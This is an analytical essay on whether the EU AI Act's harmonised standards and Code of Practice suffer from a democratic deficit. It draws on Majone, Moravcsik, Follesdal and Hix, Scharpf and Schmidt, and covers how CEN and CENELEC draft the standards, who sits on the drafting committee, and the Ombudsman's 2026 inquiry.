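# The EU democratic deficit critique of the AI Act's standards and Code of Practice

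## What is the EU's democratic deficit, and why do scholars disagree about it?

In 2024, the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act states many duties broadly and leaves much of their practical meaning to harmonised standards and a Code of Practice. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that specify the essential requirements, the Act's broad duties for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The voluntary Code of Practice, from 2025, gives providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, a way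 to show that they meet their duties. The Commission's AI Office organised its drafting. Critics object that this arrangement moves choices about rights and acceptable risk out of the reach of voters and parliaments.

That objection is a new version of an older one, that the EU has a "democratic deficit" because voters and their elected representatives have too little control over its decisions. Political scientists have argued over this claim since at least the early 1990s. Some of the best known think there is no such deficit, or that what looks like one is a good thing.

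### The standard version

The phrase has never had a single meaning. In the mid-1990s Joseph Weiler and colleagues collected the arguments then in circulation into what they called a "standard version", which belonged to no one author. Andreas Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, brought the collection up to date as five claims:

1. European integration has strengthened governments and weakened national parliaments. At home a parliament can question ministers and bring down a cabinet. When the same ministers and their officials bargain in Brussels, the parliament sees and controls much less of what they do.
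2. The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this. It can veto a proposed Commission, for instance, but the national governments decide whom to propose.
3. There are no truly European elections. National elections turn on domestic issues, and parties and the media treat European Parliament elections as mid-term contests about national governments.
4. The EU is too distant from voters. They have little electoral control over it, and they also find it hard to recognise as a democracy, since the Commission is neither quite a government nor quite a civil service and the Council makes most of its legislative decisions in secret.
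5. EU policy drifts away from what voters want. Governments can do in Brussels what parliaments, courts and organised interests would stop them from doing at home.

A variant of the fifth claim concerns organised business. Where an elected chamber dominates, interest groups have to compete with party politics. On this view, they mostly do not in the EU, and the groups that lobby there are unrepresentative. A multinational firm has a large, concentrated stake in a rule and good reason to pay for an office in Brussels, while consumers and workers each have a small stake and organise less, so policy tends to favour the owners of capital.

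Follesdal and Hix do not accept the whole list. They call the wider social democratic critique, which includes the business variant, insufficiently argued and "quite possibly incorrect". Their own complaint is narrower, and they developed it in reply to two defenders of the EU.

### The case for keeping majorities out

Giandomenico Majone made the more radical defence, arguing that much of EU policy should not be under majority control. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argues that because the EU has a small budget and no independent power to tax and spend, its institutions could extend their influence only by making rules. The result was an "almost pure type of regulatory state".

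As Follesdal and Hix summarise the argument, regulation corrects market failures, such as pollution that harms people outside the factory or a contract in which one side knows much less than the other. Such corrections should be Pareto-efficient, by which they mean that some people gain and nobody ends up worse off. If nobody loses, there is no conflict of interest for a vote to settle. If a majority controlled regulation anyway, it would pull the outcome towards its own short-term preferences, at the expense of the minority and of its own longer-term interest. Rules meant to correct market failures would then become a means of redistribution, and people who never agreed to redistribution by the EU would have reason to reject them.

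Majone also argues that elected politicians make weak promises because they hold office for only a few years and cannot bind their successors. For example, once a water company has paid for pipes that it cannot move, politicians are tempted to hold prices below cost, and a company that foresees this will not lay the pipes. Some economic historians argue that nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 because cities could not commit themselves to stable rules. The problem is worse between countries. If several governments agree to fine polluters, each will be tempted to be lenient with its own firms, and none can easily check on the others. Giving enforcement to a supranational body makes the promise more believable.

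On this view, the EU's problem is a "credibility crisis", and the solution is better procedure. Follesdal and Hix list the reforms Majone would prescribe: more transparent decisions, after-the-fact review by courts and ombudsmen, more expertise, protection for minority interests, and closer scrutiny by the media, private actors and members of parliament. Majone would have the European Parliament monitor the Commission and its spending rather than try to steer policy.

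Majone still wants expert regulators to be accountable. Elected politicians can delegate their powers, he writes, but "they cannot transfer their own legitimacy", and that loss may be the greatest drawback of delegation. His model is the American regulatory agency, which must give reasons, hold hearings and defend its decisions in court, and he complains that European regulators are both less independent and less accountable. But he never came to see elections as the remedy. In a later reply to his fellow defender Andrew Moravcsik, Majone wrote that both of them considered the democratic deficit "largely a pseudo-problem".

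Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, reached this conclusion by comparing the EU with democracies as they work in practice. EU laws face more hurdles than national ones: the Commission must propose, the Parliament must consent, and in the Council, when he wrote, a directive needed between 74 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes. Voters also have indirect control because they choose the national governments, which instruct their representatives in the Council and can recall them at will. He thought this mattered more than European elections. Where EU officials do have real autonomy, as in central banking or technical administration, many democracies insulate the same functions from political pressure at home. He did not expect voters to use extra chances to take part, since none of the five issues they cared about most (health care, education, law and order, pensions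 and social security, taxation) was primarily the EU's business. He argued that insulation may even serve the majority, because a determined minority can capture an open political process more easily than a court or a regulator. He allowed a few exceptions, including administrative procedure, where people in the United States had stronger formal rights than people in Europe.

### The reply: good results are not enough

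Follesdal and Hix grant much of this. They agree that policies that reliably leave nobody worse off can be kept out of majority politics, and they accept that EU policy may be fairly close to what the median European voter wants. They concede that if democracy only meant matching policies to present preferences, it would be hard to say what is wrong with the EU.

Their answer to Majone is mainly factual. Policies lie on a continuum from efficient to redistributive. EU spending is at the redistributive end, since it gives large sums to farmers, poor regions and research scientists, with the cost spread across taxpayers and consumers. Most single-market regulation falls between the two ends. A bigger market may make Europe richer overall, but producers who used to have a national market to themselves lose, factories bear the cost of emission limits, and some workers gain from rules on equal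 treatment. Interest rates and competition policy are closer to the efficient end, although the case for having independent bodies run them rests more on trustworthiness than on an absence of losers.

Follesdal and Hix place "consumer product standards and safety protection" at the efficient extreme, next to court rulings on property. They think such decisions have very few correct outcomes and can defensibly be insulated from politics. This makes their article harder to use against the AI Act, because a harmonised standard is, on its face, a product standard. A critic who relies on them has to show that an AI standard settles something that an ordinary product standard, such as one for toasters, does not.

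However, they write that courts and agencies might best be free from political interference "once the laws and other standards are identified", and that deciding on the standards largely settles the benefits and burdens. Taken literally, this is a stronger case for shielding the people who apply a standard from political interference than for shielding those who write it. They do not pursue the point, though, and it would be rash to base a whole critique on it.

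Even if results are good, Follesdal and Hix ask what will keep them good. A benevolent ruler may govern well for years, but the subjects cannot make the ruler stay benevolent and have no say in who comes next. Elections give them an imperfect way to do both, and sometimes remove bad leaders. Follesdal and Hix also doubt that regulators are as hard to capture as Moravcsik supposes, since the producers they regulate lobby them most heavily. They argue that the checks and balances he cites can backfire, because the more points at which someone can block a decision, the easier it is for a concentrated interest to stop what most people want, as the gun lobby has repeatedly done in the United States.

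Scholars also disagree about where preferences come from. Moravcsik takes low public interest in EU business as a given. Follesdal and Hix think it is partly a product of the institutions, because if no party takes a position on a question, there is no debate and people have little reason to care. People work out what they want from a policy partly by hearing rivals argue about it, so a policy that fits opinion today may not be the one a majority would choose after a debate. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Low interest fits both accounts equally well, and Follesdal and Hix rely on democratic theory and the history of national party systems. They do not point to an EU policy on which public debate changed the majority's mind.

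Their last point is about opposition. In a national democracy, someone who dislikes a policy can vote for the other side and remain loyal to the constitution. They argue that the EU has no alternative government or rival programme, so discontent with a particular policy becomes discontent with the EU itself, and citizens cannot tell whether the policy or the system is at fault. They therefore hold that contestation, meaning organised and public competition between rival policies and leaders, is essential to even the "thinnest" idea of democracy.

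Their practical proposals are fairly modest. Independent agencies could take on functions with no losers, such as merger control. The Commission's political programme should be open to challenge, with rival candidates for the Commission presidency, and the Council should make public who proposed what and who lost.

### Input, output and what lies between

Much of this disagreement is about what entitles anyone to make binding rules, and the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf had already named the competing answers. Authority has input legitimacy when its decisions reflect what the governed want, and output legitimacy when its decisions solve their problems. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) links input legitimacy to Abraham Lincoln's phrase government "by the people" and output legitimacy to government "for the people".

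Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, used the distinction to argue that economic integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, while the EU did not fully make up the difference. It is easier to strike down national rules that obstruct trade than to get governments to agree on common protections to replace them. If the EU provides those protections badly, it falls short on output legitimacy as well as input legitimacy.

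Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, returns to the distinction and adds that the justification a rule needs depends on what it puts at stake. A rule that interferes with life, liberty or property, or that offends deeply held convictions, needs more justification than one that benefits everybody. Against Majone, he observes that any regulation of competition creates winners and losers among competitors. Yet he reports that European product standards had broad support among governments and at least the tacit consent of the public, which helps explain why hardly anyone used to ask who had authorised them.

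Scharpf also says in the same paper that delegating to independent agencies is normal in democracies. But their independence, he says, generally rests on a law that specifies their purposes and means, and an ordinary majority can reverse their choices or take their independence away. He is also sceptical of majority rule as a remedy for the EU, because a minority will accept being outvoted only by people it feels it belongs with. Follesdal and Hix answer that a European identity might grow out of electoral competition, as national identities once did, though neither side can settle this by argument alone.

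In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third term, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between input and output. It is authority that rests on an open, inclusive and accountable process, or, in her extension of Lincoln, government "with the people". She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Publishing documents provides transparency, whereas accountability also requires a particular body to examine those who made the decisions, as the European Parliament examines Commissioners. Inclusiveness depends largely on balance, such as whether trade unions and public interest groups have the same access and influence as business.

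Schmidt takes no side on whether the EU has a democratic deficit. Her most useful claim is that giving people a real say and producing good policy can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but good procedure can do little to make up for a lack of either. Biased or incompetent procedure, however, casts doubt even on a sound decision. If she is right, Majone's proposals, which are mostly improvements in procedure, can prevent a loss of legitimacy much more easily than they can add to it.

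### What has changed since 2006

Part of the standard version is out of date. When Follesdal and Hix wrote, most EU legislation still went through a procedure in which the Parliament could do little more than delay. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, made joint decision by the Parliament and the Council the ordinary procedure, and the AI Act was adopted this way. The complaint about elections is also out of date, though less so. Since 2014 European parties have put forward lead candidates for the Commission presidency, roughly as Follesdal and Hix had suggested, but in 2019 the national leaders passed over all of them.

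The articles of the AI Act were therefore adopted about as democratically as EU law can be, and the critique applies mainly to what the Act delegates. No parliament votes on the text of a harmonised standard or of the Code of Practice. Moravcsik was reassured by the hurdles that legislation must clear, and it is an open question whether these texts face comparable ones.

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so applying their arguments to the Act is a further step, and it could fail. The debate does suggest what to look for:

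- Do the choices create losers? If a standard or a code only finds the efficient way to a goal that legislators have already set, Majone's defence covers it, and Follesdal and Hix would largely agree. If it decides how much risk some people must bear for the benefit of others, that defence falls away.
- Can the losers contest them? They would need to know that there was a choice, to have someone arguing publicly for the alternative, and to have some route by which elected politicians could reverse the decision.
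- Is the process open to scrutiny? Majone and Schmidt both ask for this, though they disagree about how much it can achieve. It means published reasons and balanced access, and a court or parliament with the power to examine what the drafters did.

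## Do the AI Act's technical standards decide political questions?

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to show that its product meets the AI Act's essential requirements. It must manage risks, look for bias in its data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify which risks matter most, how to measure bias or how accurate the software must be. The EU relies on harmonised standards to settle much of this. Whether the people who write those standards are making technical or political decisions depends on how much the Act leaves open and how free the company is to ignore the standards.

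### How a standard gets its legal force

The process, as the European Commission describes it, runs as follows:

1. The Parliament and the Council write the essential requirements into law. For high-risk systems these cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas: the eight just listed, plus quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the rules).
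3. JTC 21, a joint committee that the two organisations set up in June 2021, drafts the text. Commission officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors" and can point out problems, but they do not draft.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act. An annex maps each legal requirement to the clauses that cover it.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
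6. The citation creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat a provider that follows the standard as meeting the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

The EU has made product law in roughly this way since 1985, when its "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements, as the European Ombudsman recounts. Elected politicians vote only on that legislation. The Commission then decides what standards to request, a private committee writes them, and the Commission decides whether to accept them.

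In most cases the company then checks its own product, often against the standard. Hiring software, for example, needs no outside inspection before the company attaches the CE mark, the symbol that allows a product to circulate freely in the EU.

### Voluntary, but hard to avoid

In theory, a company can choose not to use the standard and work out for itself what the Act requires. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) doubted that many would. Following a standard is cheaper and safer, and essential requirements are often too vague to apply directly. A company that decides for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy may find out years later that a regulator disagrees.

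Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, stress that a company that does not follow the standard must prove its own compliance, while one that does can wait for an authority to show that something is wrong. They cite a 2023 opinion by an Advocate General, one of the legal advisers to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought that no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of not following the standard. He or she also saw no realistic alternatives, because nobody has a financial incentive to write competing standards.

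The law gives manufacturers a further incentive to follow the standards. Some older product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside inspection by following harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

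Most of this is legal reasoning or experience with other products. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can count how many AI providers choose not to follow the standards. A very large company with its own lawyers might make that choice, but a small one probably has almost no real choice.

### What the critics said about the draft

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention CEN and CENELEC by name, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the two organisations arguably the most important actors in it. They concluded that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur".

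Critics of leaving political questions to the AI Act's technical standards complained that the people most affected are badly placed to help write them. Consumer organisations already struggle to find the money and staff for standards committees. Most of the communities that AI systems affect have no experience of standardisation, and some have no organisation to represent them at EU level. Critics also complained that the European Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard.

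The last criticism was that the arrangement may be unlawful. EU case law limits how far the Commission can delegate rule-making to private bodies, and the standards system depends on treating CEN and CENELEC as private organisations whose work the courts do not review. But judges had begun to accept that bodies which make rules in practice cannot escape review. If standards are rules, the Commission may have given away a power it had no right to delegate. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that a law so full of value judgements "might plant a constitutional bomb" under the system.

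Much of this carries over to the Act as adopted. The legislators kept the standardisation request, the private drafting, the citation in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity. Gornet and Maxwell, who worked from the near-final text, also found that the Parliament has no veto over standards, and noted that the member states have none either. The evidence on participation is more mixed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to that standard from the beginning. A specialised consumer body can therefore take part, but this falls far short of involving rejected job applicants or benefit claimants. The legality of the delegation is still disputed, since the Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law without thereby deciding that private bodies may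 not write them.

Still, not all rule-making is political. Few voters would want a say in the format of a log file, for example. The critics also need to show that the standards contain choices on which citizens have reason to disagree.

### Choices inside the articles

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Veale searched the proposed Act for political choices left to technical standards. Legislators later revised some of the wording he quotes, but the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers all the subjects discussed here.

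Article 9 requires providers to identify and manage risks, and Veale asks which risks. The proposal invoked many rights, including human dignity, fair trial, and the rights of children and workers. The drafters of a standard could cover all of these rights, pick some, or leave the choice to the provider. They could count only harms that change an outcome for somebody, such as a refused loan, or also count harms of representation, as when a search engine reinforces a stereotype or a text analyser cannot process a dialect. They also have to decide whether to count risks to groups or only risks to individuals.

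Article 10 includes a duty to consider the assumptions behind data. Developers who train a system on school grades assume that grades measure achievement. Those who use records of past crimes have data only on crimes that somebody observed. Veale asks how much evidence such assumptions need, and whether the provider, the user, the people affected or researchers in the field should judge their relevance.

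Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is running. That may involve warning them when the system's confidence in its output is low. Someone then has to decide what counts as low, for example whether 80 per cent confidence should trigger a red warning, and in which situations. Veale argues that a standards body makes a value judgement if it decides this itself, and that if it leaves the decision to providers, it is "not really placing a standard on the market at all".

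His point about Article 14 is the most useful because it applies to all these articles. If the drafters leave a choice open, the company makes it.

Bias is the most visible of these problems and the easiest to quantify, although Veale warns against treating it as the central one.

### An illustration: two tests of a hiring system

In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A hiring system makes no mistakes and selects exactly those 90 people.

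One test for bias is whether qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being selected. The system passes this test because it selects all of them. Another test, a rule of thumb from American employment law, requires the lower selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the higher. The system fails this one because its rates are 60 per cent and 30 per cent, so the lower is only half of the higher.

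Suppose the employer still has 90 places and wants to pass the four-fifths test. It can do so by selecting 50 people from group A and 40 from group B:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified people selected | Lower selection rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select exactly the qualified | 60 | 30 | A 100%, B 100%: passes | 50%: fails |
| Adjust to meet four-fifths | 50 | 40 | A 83%, B 100%: fails | 80%: passes |

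Ten qualified people in group A lose their places to ten people in group B who did not count as qualified. The employer could satisfy both tests with 90 places, but only by turning away at least fifteen qualified people.

Whether the four-fifths test is the worse one depends on what "qualified" means. If it means holding a certificate from a course that group B could rarely afford, comparing only qualified people will miss the unfairness, while comparing selection rates will detect it. The choice of test therefore determines who loses out, and it depends on whether employers should have to correct for disadvantages that arose earlier in life, a question that people disagree about and parties campaign on.

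The same problem has arisen with real systems. Gornet and Maxwell recount that COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend, penalised African-Americans by one criterion of fairness but was fair by another. They also cite facial recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One measure compares the groups on which a system performs best and worst, but a small change in the test can change the result substantially. Averaging the errors across all groups is steadier, but it can give the same score to a system that works very badly for one group and very well for the others as to one that is acceptable for everybody. Members of the badly served group might reasonably object to the averaged measure, even if an engineer had good reason to prefer it for its steadiness.

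### Toys and job applicants

Follesdal and Hix exempted product safety from their objection to Majone, and they may have been thinking of products like toys, whose harmonised standards the EU makes by the same method as the AI Act's. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention separate standards for trampolines, chemistry sets and board games that involve smells. No group has an interest in opposing safety rules for trampolines, except perhaps the companies that make cheap ones.

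Even a toy standard contains a judgement about acceptable risk, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, because a trampoline with no risk would no longer work as a trampoline. But the family that accepts the risk also gets the fun and the lower price. With hiring software, the employer gets most of the benefit and the applicants bear most of the risk, usually without having chosen the product. Applicants also compete for the same jobs, so a change that helps one often hurts another.

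The ten requested standards do not all raise the same difficulty. Those on cybersecurity and quality management look fairly close to toy safety standards. Logging does too at first sight, although Veale worries that a duty to record everything that might reveal a risk could justify collecting a great deal of personal data. Majone's defence is plausible for these standards. But when drafters decide which harms count, how to measure bias or how much error is tolerable, they allocate rights and risks between people with opposed interests. Follesdal and Hix's objection applies to these choices because they create losers.

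### Can a standard certify respect for rights?

Gornet and Maxwell argue from a legal perspective that harmonised standards and the CE mark cannot attest to respect for fundamental rights. The EU had never used them for this purpose before the AI Act, they write. An engineer can specify the temperature a component must withstand, and a laboratory can test it, but whether a system discriminates unlawfully depends on the context, and only a judge can finally decide it. A fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which the law does not recognise, and a company that met it would have little reason to improve.

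They also expect the CE mark to mislead people. Consumers already take it for a guarantee of quality, but a product can carry the mark without a public authority's approval, and the mark has appeared on faulty breast implants. A citizen who sees it on an AI system may assume someone has checked that the system respects rights. A company could also pick whichever recognised measure of fairness makes its product look best.

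Gornet and Maxwell, drawing on work by Johann Laux and colleagues, would keep the standards but limit them to what they can do well. A standard could set out how to run a risk management system, what to document, and how to calculate every known measure of fairness, so that buyers and regulators can compare products. Regulators and judges, not the people writing the standard, would choose the right measure for a given use, set an acceptable score and decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They would do this case by case, with better information than they have now.

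The best reply to the democratic critique is to leave the technical work with CEN and CENELEC and take the political choices away from them. This fits current law, because the presumption of conformity covers the AI Act's own requirements and does not protect an employer from a claim under discrimination law.

This approach has two difficulties. First, as Gornet and Maxwell concede, the legal effect of harmonised standards pushes standards writers towards setting thresholds, because a company wants to know whether it has complied and cannot learn this from a list of measures. Second, courts act only when somebody sues. A rejected applicant may never learn that a machine ranked the applications, let alone which measure its makers used to test it. Until a case arrives, the company's own choice stands. Disclosure would mostly help people with lawyers or the support of an organisation.

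### What the system has produced so far

The usual justification for leaving rules to experts is that they get results, which is a claim to output legitimacy. On the AI Act, their record so far is poor. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and gave them until August, and they missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

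By the summer of 2026, the high-risk duties were about to take effect and companies had no cited standard to follow. The legislators postponed the duties. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amending regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline of 2 August. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

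CEN and CENELEC are only partly to blame for the delay. In the recitals, the European Union's legislators also attributed it to the late arrival of common specifications and other guidance, and to the failure to set up national authorities on time. Common specifications, the Commission's own fallback, were therefore no quicker than the standards, and it is not obvious that a parliamentary committee would have done better.

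The delay will still have effects after 2027. A company that puts a hiring system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

The episode offers evidence both for and against the democratic critique. Elected legislators were able to step in through the ordinary procedure. But they were reacting to deadlines that private committees had missed, and they changed the date of the duties without voting on the content of any standard. They also required the Commission to request more standards, to help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together.

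CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for defining, running and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI. It is close to the kind of standard Gornet and Maxwell recommend, so it is a weak test of the critics' case. The standards on risk management, data quality and accuracy would be a better test, but they were still in development as of 21 October 2026, so nobody could yet point to a cited AI standard that favoured one group of applicants over another.

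## Who writes the standards, and who can hold the writers to account?

Until JTC 21 finishes its more contentious standards, critics can judge the committee mainly by its members. This is hard to do because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of them.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, is an attempt to reconstruct the list. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, and added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. It found 143 people:

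| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies sent one person, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

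The sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. The Commission had no official statistics but acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

Thirteen months later, the European Commission gave a different account in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

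Both figures could be right, depending on how consultants are classed. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had described themselves as independents, the business share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent, and the other 62 per cent would support the Commission's statement. The Commission does not say how the questionnaire classed consultants or how many people answered it, and the results are on a platform closed to outsiders.

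The two methods may also be biased in opposite directions. Consultants have an obvious motive to advertise on LinkedIn, though the Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in what people write there. People who care about inclusiveness are probably the most likely to fill in a form about it. Because the Commission's figure combines four groups, it does not contradict the Observatory's 9 per cent, which covers civil society alone.

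### What a seat is worth

National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, vote on the drafts, and a seat on the committee does not carry a vote. Each body works out its position in a national "mirror committee". The Observatory looked at three mirror committees and found that industry made up more than half of each. In the British one, 2 of 89 members came from civil society.

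A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert told the Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for a consumer organisation, described experts from one company backing each other from different national delegations. These are critics' recollections, and nobody can check them against minutes, but the rules allow what they describe. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, although the rules require heads of delegation to keep to the agreed national position.

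Small groups can still have influence, because few people do the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work closely and at most five write the text. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society members have no vote at the end of the process, but they told the Observatory that they were improving the protection of rights.

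EU law guarantees four bodies a part in standardisation. The European Commission puts their average yearly EU funding at €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told the Observatory that collecting feedback and taking part in meetings was already a full-time job. The Commission's evaluation found that EU money offsets most of these bodies' costs, but that slow procedures and a lack of expertise in standardisation still hold them back.

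This fits the older complaint that business organises better than consumers and workers. The Commission reasonably answers part of it by saying that turning legal duties into specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the result. If JTC 21 adopted the rules for the Commission's expert groups, members would have to declare that they had no conflicts of interest, and every company that sells AI systems would have to leave. The remaining members might well write standards that nobody could follow.

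That is a good argument for including companies, but it does not explain why the public should not know who they are. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, and the committee's platform records only which national body appointed each expert.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Observatory had already requested some of these documents, and officials replied in August that they had none showing whom the experts worked for.

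The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the two organisations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent case law.

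In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and assess the result, but it conceded almost nothing on openness. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own procedures, and their rules keep working documents internal. The Commission argued that releasing these documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. It added that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to read the law does not extend to drafts and minutes.

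The Commission also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry before the national bodies vote. This is a real opportunity, but commenters see one finished text, without the alternatives that the committee rejected or the names of those who argued for them. The code of conduct asks participants not to reveal who took part. This rule may help experts compromise, but it rules out the public rivalry between positions that Follesdal and Hix mean by contestation. It also falls short of Majone's requirement that regulators give reasons that outsiders can examine.

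In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dated 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the committee, but wrote that important issues remained. The Court of Justice had never decided whether the public interest might require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

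The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their work meaningfully, and was trying to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The title of her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasises that request.

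Both sides can find support in this inquiry. The finding clears the Commission of administering the system badly, but that is a narrower question than whether the system gives citizens enough control. The Ombudsman also cannot compel the Commission to do anything, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Still, her inquiry is the kind of after-the-fact scrutiny that Majone recommends. The Commission had to explain itself publicly and in detail, and her office inspected documents that the Observatory could not get.

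### What the courts have left open

The limit on delegation that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had in mind comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise. Delegating wide discretion would let the recipient make policy and the institution escape responsibility.

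On that test, a private committee can probably set the format of a log file, but it is much less certain that it can decide how to measure bias. Defenders of the system can reply that the Commission delegates nothing, since CEN and CENELEC write a voluntary document and only the Commission gives it legal effect.

Two later judgments are relevant to this reply. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building in Dublin. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court said it could, because the standard was part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work and publishing the reference.

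In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to four standards, three of them on toys, but the Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were therefore right that judges would treat these standards as law, but the legal upheaval they expected to follow has not happened. Neither case required the Court to decide whether the Commission may leave the drafting to private bodies. Other rulings suggest that the Court might be lenient. In 2014 it allowed an EU agency some discretion over short selling, because legislators had set criteria and courts could review the decisions. In 2022, in a case on cigarette tests, it declined to find a law invalid merely because the tobacco industry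 had helped to write the international standards the law relied on.

An AI standard would be a harder case than any of these, because the agency was a public body and the cigarette tests measured tar and nicotine. The Court has also tied the status of harmonised standards to the Commission's control over them, so it matters how much control the Commission really has. The Commission maintains that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard matches the law and its drafters have followed the procedure. If a standard settled who bears the errors of a hiring system, and the Commission had checked only that the text was compatible with the Act, a claimant could argue that a private committee had exercised the discretion that *Meroni* forbids. The Ombudsman's phrase about "discretionary choices" would help such a claimant, although she did not mention *Meroni*.

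### A check that worked

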